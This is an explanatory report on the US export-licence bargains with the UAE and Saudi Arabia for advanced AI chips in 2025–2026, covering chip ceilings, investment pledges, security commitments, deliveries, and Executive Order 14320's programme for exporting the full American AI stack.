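# The Gulf chip deals as a template for exporting the full American AI stack

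## Export licences for AI chips and the Gulf agreements of May 2025

The Gulf chip deals are a set of agreements, first announced in May 2025, that opened the way for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia to buy large numbers of advanced American AI chips. Both governments promised large investments in the United States. The UAE also promised safeguards against diversion, which is the transfer of chips to a buyer or country without authorisation. American companies took a large role in the planned data centres. In July 2025 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14320, which made it national policy to promote exports of the "full stack" of chips, cloud services, models and applications, sold together as a package. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Saudi and Emirati partnerships could become prototypes for later American agreements if Washington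 kept effective oversight of them.

The bargaining power behind the deals came from American export law, which had required a licence for such chips in the Gulf since 2023.

### Chips, controls and licences

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many simple calculations at once, as training or running a large AI model mostly requires. An advanced AI chip is one powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known ones, and its H100 is the usual standard of comparison. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), then both researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, put the world's largest AI data centre in May 2025 at around 200,000 H100s. They also estimated that one GB200, from Nvidia's following generation, equals about 2.5 H100s. The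 number of chips in a deal therefore means little without the chip model, since 100,000 GB200s do the work of roughly 250,000 H100s.

The controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. BIS revised and extended the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It gave a military reason, which the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* as preventing Beijing from buying or making high-end chips critical for military advantage. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy illustrate the scale involved by comparing the biggest commercial AI sites with El Capitan, the American government supercomputer that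 runs advanced nuclear simulations, which has far fewer chips, at 44,000. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), described a wider aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can use for any frontier AI models, including civilian ones.

In 2023, the Biden administration extended these controls to the Middle East, including the Gulf, and Central Asia, partly because it feared that chips sold there would end up in China (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

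An export licence is the US government's permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues it under powers Congress granted in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, as BIS noted in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). An exporter needs a licence for each controlled transaction unless a published exception applies. Since October 2024, BIS has also been able to vet a foreign data centre in advance, after which American companies may make repeated shipments to it under one general authorisation, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain in *Export License Exception Expanded*.

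The Commerce Department also contains the International Trade Administration (ITA), which promotes American exports and helps companies find foreign customers. ITA cannot license chip exports, which is the job of BIS. The two agencies' roles overlap somewhat, because BIS counts economic objectives and American technology leadership as part of its mission, alongside national security. A company that has ITA's full help with a sale may still have to wait for a licence from BIS.

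### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden presidency, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set one licensing system for the whole world. It sorted countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, stayed shut out. Everyone else faced limits, and that middle group included the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy give the main numbers:

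- A company in the middle group could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.
- Each country could receive the equivalent of 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, and could double that by signing an agreement with Washington.
- Companies that met strict security standards could go beyond the national limit.
- An American cloud provider with trusted status could place up to 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one of these countries, and 25 per cent in the group as a whole.

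The aim was to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and allied countries while allowing most ordinary trade, and to give other governments a reason to adopt American security standards.

The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was withdrawing the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and soured relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster, most of the text was not formally removed from the regulations until 19 November 2026. In the meantime, the Gulf states still needed licences for advanced chips,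 but they had to negotiate how many they could get because there was no general quota scheme.

### The companies and the officials

The main Emirati company is G42, an Abu Dhabi firm that the UAE treats as its national AI champion. Under President Biden, American officials spent months helping to broker an agreement between G42 and Microsoft, but failed to reach a broader one with the UAE government. Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, a new subsidiary of the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain plans to work in every layer of the AI business, from data centres to applications.

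Nvidia supplies most of the chips in question. The large American cloud companies, known as hyperscalers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and Oracle), run data centres and rent out computing power over a network. Just Security observed in *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not appear to be the biggest players in the first Emirati project, in which OpenAI and Oracle were prominent.

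In Washington the best-known advocates were Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses BIS and ITA, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the time. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Lutnick argued for the Emirati agreement on the grounds that American companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region, with guarantees against diversion. The administration also argued that if the United States did not sell AI chips to the Middle East, China would.

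That last argument was weak as a description of 2025. Just Security cited public reporting that SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, had produced about 200,000 of one model in 2024 and would produce about 400,000 AI chips in 2025, too few to meet demand even within China. The first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000. The argument was harder to dismiss as a forecast, because data centre programmes run for years and Chinese output could grow. Officials wary of China were unconvinced, and the deals reportedly split the administration.

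### The announcements in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi

President Trump's tour of the Gulf began in Riyadh on 13 May 2025, the day BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025), presented a Saudi package worth $600 billion, of which the largest item was nearly $142 billion in arms sales. On AI, the Saudi company DataVolt planned to invest $20 billion in data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States, and a group that included Google, Oracle and the chip designer AMD committed $80 billion to technology in both countries. The White House mentioned neither Humain nor any chip licence. In a separate announcement that day, NVIDIA (2025) and Humain described plans for data centres of up to 500 megawatts with several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, beginning with 18,000 of the GB300 model.

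Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the two presidents attended the unveiling of a campus for AI data centres with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, ten times the Humain figure. G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it, starting with 1 gigawatt. The Commerce Department called it the largest such deployment outside the United States and said that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Only American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers would be allowed to use the computing power. The White House said the UAE had agreed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE (*President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals*, 2025).

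Neither government published the number of chips. According to press reports collected by Just Security, the UAE would receive 500,000 a year, with one fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that the Diffusion Rule could have let many hundreds of thousands of chips into the whole Gulf by 2027, divided among several companies. Policy therefore changed less than the two administrations' rhetoric might suggest, but the change was still large, because at the reported rate the UAE alone would receive a million chips in two years.

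### Frameworks, contracts and licences

Of the three kinds of document involved in the Gulf agreements of May 2025, only an export licence gives permission to ship chips. Much of the confusion about the agreements comes from treating every announcement as if it gave that permission.

In a framework agreement, two governments state what they intend to do together. The one with the UAE is called the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". In the version that the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the United States "will facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, and the two sides are to set up a working group within 30 days. The text does not specify a number of chips or grant a licence. The two countries' press releases on the campus also differ in their use of the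 word "agreement". In the American release, Lutnick welcomed "today's agreement", but in the Emirati version, which the UAE Embassy issued as *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*, the same sentence opens with "the announcement of the campus".

Contracts and partnerships between companies, such as Nvidia's arrangement with Humain, are separate from the agreements between governments. Another example is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi planned by G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. OpenAI stressed in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that it had worked closely with the US government on the plan, but the partners are companies. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington likewise called the campus an "industry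 collaboration" under the governments' partnership. Nvidia can sign a supply contract at any time, but it cannot deliver on one in the Gulf until BIS has authorised the export.

The export licence matters most in practice. Just Security noted in 2025 that opponents inside the administration, who had lost the initial debate, could still slow approvals or add conditions, and that Washington could limit or withdraw licences if a partner broke its promises. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the threat to refuse future licences the strongest tool the United States has, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years.

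Later agreements linked the framework more closely to export licences. In *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce stated openly that it had agreed to authorise up to 300,000 chips through 2028. One third are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and two thirds are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which was by then the administration's official name for AI.

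### From May 2025 to December 2026

- **13 May 2025.** BIS announces the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule. In Riyadh, President Trump presents the $600 billion Saudi package, and Nvidia and Humain announce their partnership.
- **15 May 2025.** The UAE and the United States unveil the Abu Dhabi campus and their AI partnership.
- **23 July 2025.** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, and President Trump signs Executive Order 14320 on exports of the American AI stack.
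- **November 2025.** President Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman conclude further agreements, which the White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025), describes as building on the May visit.
- **July 2026.** The United States moves the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members can use the most favourable licence exceptions. The UAE Embassy, in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, presents the step as recognition of a trusted partner.
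- **19 November 2026.** A new BIS rule takes effect. It formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, restricts remote access to chips by Chinese companies and adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.
- **23 November 2026.** The Commerce Department announces the Qatar deal.
- **30 November 2026.** Nvidia announces that its partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, as Morningstar reported in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

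It is unclear whether Washington can repeat the approach elsewhere. Its leverage in the Gulf depended on an existing licence requirement, and Just Security predicted in 2025 that officials might impose such requirements on other countries to recreate that leverage. The rule of November 2026 did extend them to five more countries, though the official reason was that Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Whatever the motive, those five governments now have a reason to bargain with Washington, but a licence requirement cannot give them the sovereign wealth funds or spare energy that made the Gulf states attractive partners.

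The approach also commits Washington to continuing oversight. The Qatar deal runs through 2028 and requires BIS to keep checking who uses the chips, whether in person or over a network. Because the chips will wear out, a partner that fills a data centre in 2026 will want replacements between about 2029 and 2031, and it will need approval from an administration that did not make the deal.

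## The terms of the UAE and Saudi deals

A deal on the Gulf model is an agreement between governments that trades access to American chips for investment, security commitments and a large role for American companies. It has six terms:

- an agreement between the two governments
- a ceiling on the number of chips
- a division of the chips between the partner's national AI company and US operators, meaning American companies, usually large cloud providers, that run data centres in the partner country
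- investment by the partner in the United States
- security commitments
- export approval in stages

The UAE settled most of its terms in outline in May 2025. Saudi Arabia started with contracts between companies and signed a government agreement on AI six months later, so the two deals are more alike in their results than in how they came about.

### Government agreements and security commitments

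Washington and Abu Dhabi promised a joint working group within 30 days of their May 2025 framework, but it did not hold its first interagency meeting until 26 March 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. At that meeting, American officials called their commitments, including the UAE's continued access to chips, ironclad, but tied that access to "demonstrable security compliance".

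Saudi Arabia had no such framework in the summer of 2025. Chavez (2025), in the CSET study *U.S. AI Statecraft*, found no announced agreement between the two governments that covered the Saudi AI projects. Oversight depended on ordinary export controls, Saudi governance and the companies' own compliance systems. On 19 November 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership (*Joint Statement*, 2025). The partnership aims to use the kingdom's land, energy and location to build AI clusters for local, regional and global demand (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’*, 2025).

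The White House called what appears to be the same document a memorandum of understanding. It was one item in a package that also covered civil nuclear power, critical minerals, a defence agreement, nearly 300 tanks and future deliveries of F-35 fighters. AI was much more central to the Emirati agreement of May 2025.

Both governments made security commitments, but more detail is public about the UAE's. The UAE has a scheme called the "Regulated Technology Environment". Al Otaiba said that approved Emirati buyers would have to follow physical and cybersecurity protocols, with regular audits and oversight by both governments. According to Reuters, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China. The White House said only that the Saudi memorandum protects American technology from foreign influence.

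### Chip ceilings and shares

The best-known number in either deal, a limit of 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, comes from anonymous sources. Freifeld reported in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* (Reuters, May 2025) that a preliminary agreement set this limit from 2025 until at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030. The total would be 1.5 million chips over three years or 3 million over six. One-fifth, or 100,000 chips a year, would go to G42, and the rest to companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

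A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2025) estimated that G42 could buy computing power equal to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. This is more than the other reported numbers imply. Buying 100,000 chips a year for three years would give G42 300,000 chips, equal to about 750,000 H100s if each chip matches 2.5 H100s, the usual estimate for Nvidia's GB200. Bloomberg's sources must have assumed more powerful chips in later years, a longer agreement or both.

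The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in January 2026 that a gigawatt of computing capacity needs roughly 500,000 chips. Under the reported ceiling, the UAE could import enough chips for about one gigawatt a year, so filling the planned 5-gigawatt campus would take about five years. Approved buyers in the UAE have not needed individual licences since July 2026, so it is unclear whether the ceiling still applies.

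Humain's export approval sets a limit for that company, but no national ceiling has been reported for Saudi Arabia. The other figures are company plans. In November 2025 Humain and Nvidia raised their target to as many as 600,000 chips over three years, for sites in both Saudi Arabia and the United States. The same week, Amazon (2025) announced that its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, and Humain planned to put up to 150,000 AI chips in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh. Saudi Arabia has both kinds of buyer, a national company and a US operator, but no reported rule for dividing chips between them.

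A share of the chips is also different from a share of control. Chavez compared who would run each project and found considerable variety:

- At Stargate UAE, G42 would own and run the buildings, while OpenAI, Oracle and others would supply and run the models, software and cloud services.
- At the Riyadh AI Zone, Amazon would run the cloud.
- At the data centres with Nvidia chips that Humain announced in May 2025, Humain would own and run everything itself.

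An American company's chips may sit in a building that G42 owns, and Humain may run American chips without an American operator. The reported 80 per cent share for American companies in the UAE probably overstates their physical control and leaves out their influence through software.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus is planned to reach 5 gigawatts. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce described it as a single site of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres) with nuclear, solar and gas power and a science park. Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI and other partners, is only the first phase of the campus, but the two are often treated as one project, and some writers use "Stargate UAE" for both.

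Construction began in 2025. Estimates of the cost of Stargate UAE differ by a factor of two. Reuters put it at $30 billion in September 2026, in a report The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Chavez had estimated $14.4 billion a year earlier, with around 100,000 GB300 chips in the initial phase. At the Middle East Institute's rate, 100,000 chips would use only about 200 megawatts, so the lower estimate may cover much less than the full gigawatt.

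War has since complicated the larger plan. After American and Israeli air strikes in 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location, near an air base that houses American troops. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of one campus. They said officials were considering underground buildings, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains.

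G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and two of the sources expected the first phase to continue in Abu Dhabi with added protection. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect cost or timing. The 2025 security commitments dealt with diversion and unauthorised access, not with physical defence against an attack by another state, which is expensive. An American company that agrees to operate in the Gulf now has to share the risk of such an attack.

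Electricity is another limit. At full capacity, the campus could consume power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### Humain and its suppliers

Saudi Arabia has no single project of comparable size. Humain has instead signed agreements with several competing chip companies:

- With NVIDIA, it had the 500-megawatt plan of May 2025.
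- With AMD, Nvidia's main rival, it agreed a $10 billion deal for another 500 megawatts over five years.
- With Qualcomm, it planned 200 megawatts from 2026.
- It also formed a partnership with Groq, a start-up that designs AI chips.

Fortune (2025) reported the AMD, Qualcomm and Groq agreements. The AMD plan later grew into a joint venture that includes Cisco and aims for 1 gigawatt by 2030. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* adds a partnership with Elon Musk's xAI and a planned 2-gigawatt cluster with Luma AI, which develops AI models.

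Adding these numbers together would be a mistake, because some agreements with different partners may cover the same buildings, and Humain's overall target is lower than the sum. Middle East AI News reported in September 2026 that Humain was aiming for up to 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2034.

Having several suppliers gives Humain some bargaining power with Nvidia, but all its American suppliers need export approval from Washington. Even with the deals, Saudi Arabia does not rely exclusively on American AI. Fortune noted that some Saudi companies, including the oil company Aramco, had spoken openly about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Humain itself has an agreement with the French company Mistral AI, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. The UAE's position is firmer, at least in public. In May 2026 Al Otaiba said that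 the country was "all in on American tech" and was not diversifying.

### What the partners invest in return

The UAE has promised to invest in the American economy in exchange for Washington letting G42 buy Nvidia's chips. This investment is on top of the price of the chips, which G42 still has to pay.

The UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years in sectors that include AI, energy, manufacturing, aviation and health care. More specifically, it committed to match its own data centres with American ones. Some of the money for the American data centres was to go to Stargate, the joint venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank build AI data centres in the United States.

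It is less clear how Washington measures the exchange. The matching rule compares data centre capacity, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* described the bargain as a billion dollars of investment for a billion dollars' worth of chips. The two measures can give different results, because a data centre with its chips costs much more than the buildings and power supply alone.

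Saudi Arabia raised its $600 billion pledge of May 2025 to almost $1 trillion in November. The White House said the money would go to infrastructure, technology and industry, but gave no rule tying American data centres to Saudi ones. The timing suggests that the pledge is connected to chips, since Washington approved Humain's purchases the day after Trump received the crown prince at the White House. This is weaker evidence than the UAE's written commitment to match data centres. Humain's plan to place some of its 600,000 Nvidia chips in the United States would have a similar effect, though this is a company's plan rather than a term of the deal.

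Both totals are hard to check. In 2026 Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, reviewed a progress report that showed the UAE well ahead of its first-year targets, according to the UAE Embassy, which is an interested party. Gulf funds invested heavily in the United States before these deals, and the public descriptions of the pledges do not separate new investment from money that would have gone there anyway.

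### Why the licences took until autumn

President Trump announced the Emirati deal in May 2025, but G42 did not receive its approval until November. The main reported reason for the delay was the investment term. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by investingLive (2025), Lutnick would not approve the chips until the Emiratis finalised their American investments. Concerns about the UAE's ties to China added to the delay. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks were both frustrated because they had hoped to use the agreement to showcase American technology exports.

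The security terms were also unfinished. Chavez wrote in October that the UAE had made broad commitments in May but that the two governments had yet to settle the detailed conditions or how to enforce them. Outsiders cannot tell which problem held up the licences longer, and an official who wanted more investment could easily cite security as well.

American buyers did not have to wait as long. The Commerce Department approved licences for Microsoft in September, and the company disclosed them on 3 November as part of a planned $15.2 billion investment in the UAE. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), noted that this came despite President Trump's statement that Nvidia's top chips would not leave the United States. By early October, BIS had also issued licences worth several billion dollars to American customers, including Oracle,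 for projects in the UAE, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). The part of the deal for American companies was therefore already under way when newspapers described the deal as stalled in early October.

The U.S. Department of Commerce approved chip purchases by the two national companies, G42 and Humain, on 19 November, the day Rubio and Prince Faisal signed the Saudi partnership. Under its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips", measured in GB300s, a Blackwell model.

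The wording could mean 35,000 chips for each company or 35,000 in total. Most accounts take it as 35,000 each, including Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025), which reported the approvals before the official announcement. The figure is a maximum, so neither company has to buy that many. It is measured in computing power, so a company that chose a more powerful chip would be allowed fewer of them.

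For G42, 35,000 chips is about a third of its reported share for a single year. For Humain, it is enough to cover the 18,000 chips in the first Nvidia phase, with 17,000 left over. The number is small compared with the May announcements, but counting each chip as 2.5 H100s, it equals about 87,500 H100s for one company, well above the AI Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a whole country.

The Commerce Department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and assigned BIS to monitor compliance. Al Otaiba (2025) welcomed the decision in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* and pointed there to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy, chip manufacturing and minerals.

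### Deliveries and working data centres by late 2026

The first chips under the Emirati agreement arrived nearly a year after the agreement was announced. Al Otaiba announced the delivery on 8 May 2026 at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). Lokmat Times' *UAE-US AI partnership sets 'global benchmark' for secure tech cooperation* linked the shipment to the November 2025 approval, which would put delivery about six months after approval. The UAE Embassy confirms the shipment but does not say how many chips it included.

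Other advanced American AI chips had probably reached the country before these. In September 2024 the Biden administration approved exports to a data centre that Microsoft operates there.

Stargate UAE was still undelivered on 17 November 2026, when IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described the first 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year". Other sources give different figures for the capacity due in 2026. The UAE Embassy gives 500 megawatts, while Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* gives 250 and mentions unconfirmed estimates of 300 and 500. The 200-megawatt figure has been in use the longest, since Al Otaiba used it in May 2025 and Reuters was still using it in September 2026. The chips approved for G42 in November 2025 would use roughly 70 of those megawatts, so the rest would need chips that American companies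 own or that G42 buys without a licence under the July 2026 rules.

Saudi Arabia's plans are smaller than the UAE's, but it has made more progress on them. By September 2026 Humain was selling a cloud service that runs on Nvidia's B300 chips. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce was among the first customers, and Humain reported that customers were using over 90 per cent of the capacity. Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI for Saudi Arabia AI infrastructure* reports that a separate system with AMD chips was also working, and that up to 250 megawatts more were due to follow from the second half of 2027. Adobe had begun moving some of its regional AI work to Humain's Qualcomm machines.

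High utilisation is easier to reach in a small data centre, and Humain expects its Nvidia cloud to grow only to about 35 megawatts by mid-2027. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* describes its earlier aim of opening two 100-megawatt data centres, in Riyadh and Dammam, in early 2026. The newer figure is about a sixth of that total, although it excludes capacity using AMD and Qualcomm chips.

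In October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 megawatts more with Nvidia, of which an unnamed American customer would take 50, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) relayed The National's breakdown:

- 14 megawatts with about 6,000 B300 chips, beginning in the last quarter of 2026
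- 70 megawatts with about 21,000 chips of the next generation, Vera Rubin, in mid-2027, subject to final agreements

Without the American customer's part, the plan amounts to 34 megawatts. Humain had already forecast 35 megawatts for its cloud, and the figures are so close that the two probably overlap.

### Published, reported and secret terms

The table compares the two deals as they stood in late 2026. "Published" means a government or company involved has stated the term publicly, and "reported" means the term comes from journalists' sources.

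| Term | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Government agreement | AI Acceleration Partnership, May 2025 (published) | Strategic AI Partnership, November 2025 (published) |
| Ceiling on chips | 500,000 a year until at least 2027 (reported) | No national ceiling reported |
| Division of chips | 20% to G42, 80% to American companies (reported) | No ratio reported; Humain and Amazon plan separate sites (published) |
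| Main projects | 5 GW campus, beginning with the 1 GW Stargate UAE (published); campus likely to be dispersed (reported) | Humain data centres with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm chips; Amazon's AI Zone (published) |
| Investment in the US | $1.4 trillion over ten years, plus data centres that match those in the UAE (published) | Almost $1 trillion (published) |
| Security commitments | Regulated Technology Environment (published in outline) | Protection from foreign influence (published in outline) |
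| Approval for the national company, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent (published) | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent (published) |
| Approvals for US operators | Microsoft (published); Oracle and others (reported) | None disclosed by October 2025 |
| Delivery | First Nvidia chips in May 2026 (published), number undisclosed | Nvidia and AMD systems in use by September 2026 (published), number undisclosed |
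| Stargate UAE and Humain's Nvidia cloud | First 200 MW due in 2026, not yet reported live on 17 November | Live; about 35 MW planned by mid-2027 (published) |

Some of the most important terms are secret. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute urged the Commerce Department to publish the security and reporting requirements behind the November approvals, and to set a clear timetable for the period between approval and delivery. It argued that companies could then plan data centres with more confidence. Publishing the requirements would also help outsiders judge whether the UAE and Saudi Arabia accepted the same conditions, which they can't infer from the matching figure of 35,000 chips.

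### A working definition

Some features of these deals could change without making them a different kind of arrangement. One is the UAE's 5-gigawatt campus, since Saudi Arabia has nothing like it and the UAE may split its campus up. Another is the 80/20 division, since Qatar's deal of November 2026 gives its national company one third. Nvidia's position as the dominant supplier is a third, since Humain also buys from AMD and Qualcomm. An annual national cap also seems incidental, because the only firm limit known in the Saudi case is the one in Humain's approval.

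The template, then, is a bargain between Washington and a government whose companies need American permission to buy advanced AI chips. Washington grants the permission in stages, both to a national AI company and to US operators in the country. In return, the partner government commits to invest in the United States and accepts American security conditions. The investment commitment is the least certain part of this definition. It evidently mattered in the UAE deal, where it reportedly delayed the licences, but nothing published links the Saudi investment pledge to chips.

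This definition excludes the partnership Microsoft and G42 signed in April 2024, although that deal included American chips, an American operator and binding security rules. The agreement was between two companies, and the investment went the other way, with Microsoft putting $1.5 billion into G42.

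## What counts as the full American AI stack

The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia were mainly about chips. The "full stack" that the Trump administration set out to export also includes data, models, security and applications. Two official texts of 23 July 2025 describe it, and in April 2026 the Commerce Department issued eligibility rules for these exports. Under those rules, a package can contain a good deal of foreign work and still count as American, and a buyer can take just one layer.

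### The export passage of the AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has three pillars: faster innovation, American infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Exports come first in the third pillar. The full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says the United States must export its stack of hardware, models, software, applications and standards "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It argues that if American companies don't meet foreign demand, these countries will turn to America's rivals.

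The recommendation was for the Commerce Department to collect proposals for full-stack packages from groups of companies and select some of them. Other agencies would then help arrange deals that met American-approved security requirements and standards. The passage does not include a list of the alliance's members or a procedure for joining, so in practice a country joins by buying one of the packages.

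The same pillar calls for stricter enforcement of export controls. The administration wanted to explore technology that verifies a chip's location, and to check more often how buyers use chips in countries with a high risk of diversion. It gave the Commerce Department a leading role in both exports and enforcement.

### Executive Order 14320

The same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). It was one of three orders that, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, put some of the plan's recommendations into effect. Its stated purpose is worldwide adoption of American AI technologies, standards and governance models, to strengthen relations with allies and secure American "technological dominance". A separate policy clause adds the aim of making other countries less dependent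 on AI from America's adversaries.

The order told the Commerce Secretary to establish the American AI Exports Program and to invite proposals from consortia, which are groups of companies that together offer a package. Each proposal must:

- include a full-stack package
- name the target countries or regional blocs
- explain in outline who will build, own and operate the data centres
- specify the federal support the companies want
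- comply with American export controls, outbound investment rules and policies on end users.

The Commerce Secretary selects the packages after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Under the order, Commerce had 90 days, until 21 October 2025, to set up the programme, and companies would have at most 90 days to apply once Commerce called for proposals. The order set no separate deadline for the call, which came in April 2026.

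Selected packages get priority access to federal finance. A committee chaired by the Secretary of State, the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, coordinates the money. The order cites the laws behind each financing tool, and these correspond to three agencies that the Action Plan names:

- the Export-Import Bank, for direct loans and loan guarantees
- the US International Development Finance Corporation, for equity investments, co-financing, political risk insurance and credit guarantees
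- the US Trade and Development Agency, for technical assistance and feasibility studies.

None of this is new money. The agencies have to work within existing law and whatever funds Congress has appropriated.

The order also gives no exemption from export controls, as the White House repeated in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). Selection can move a consortium's licence application up the queue at BIS but does not guarantee approval. The Gulf states therefore still needed the permission they had bargained for in May 2025.

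### The five layers

The order divides the stack into five layers, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page describes each in plainer terms:

1. Hardware and infrastructure: chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services. Commerce also counts data centres and their cooling systems.
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems: the tools that collect, manage, clean and prepare data for a model.
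3. AI models and systems, whether large general models or specialised ones.
4. Security and cybersecurity: whatever protects the models, the data and the infrastructure underneath.
5. Applications: the finished product that does a job in, for example, health care, education or agriculture.

A hospital that wants AI to help read X-rays would use five layers of technology. The first is the data centre that does the computing. The second is the software that sorts old X-rays and labels them with what doctors found. The third is the model trained on those labelled X-rays, the fourth is the security that protects the model and the patients' files from intruders, and the fifth is the program on the radiologist's screen. The hospital could buy each layer from a different company, whereas a full-stack package would provide all five together.

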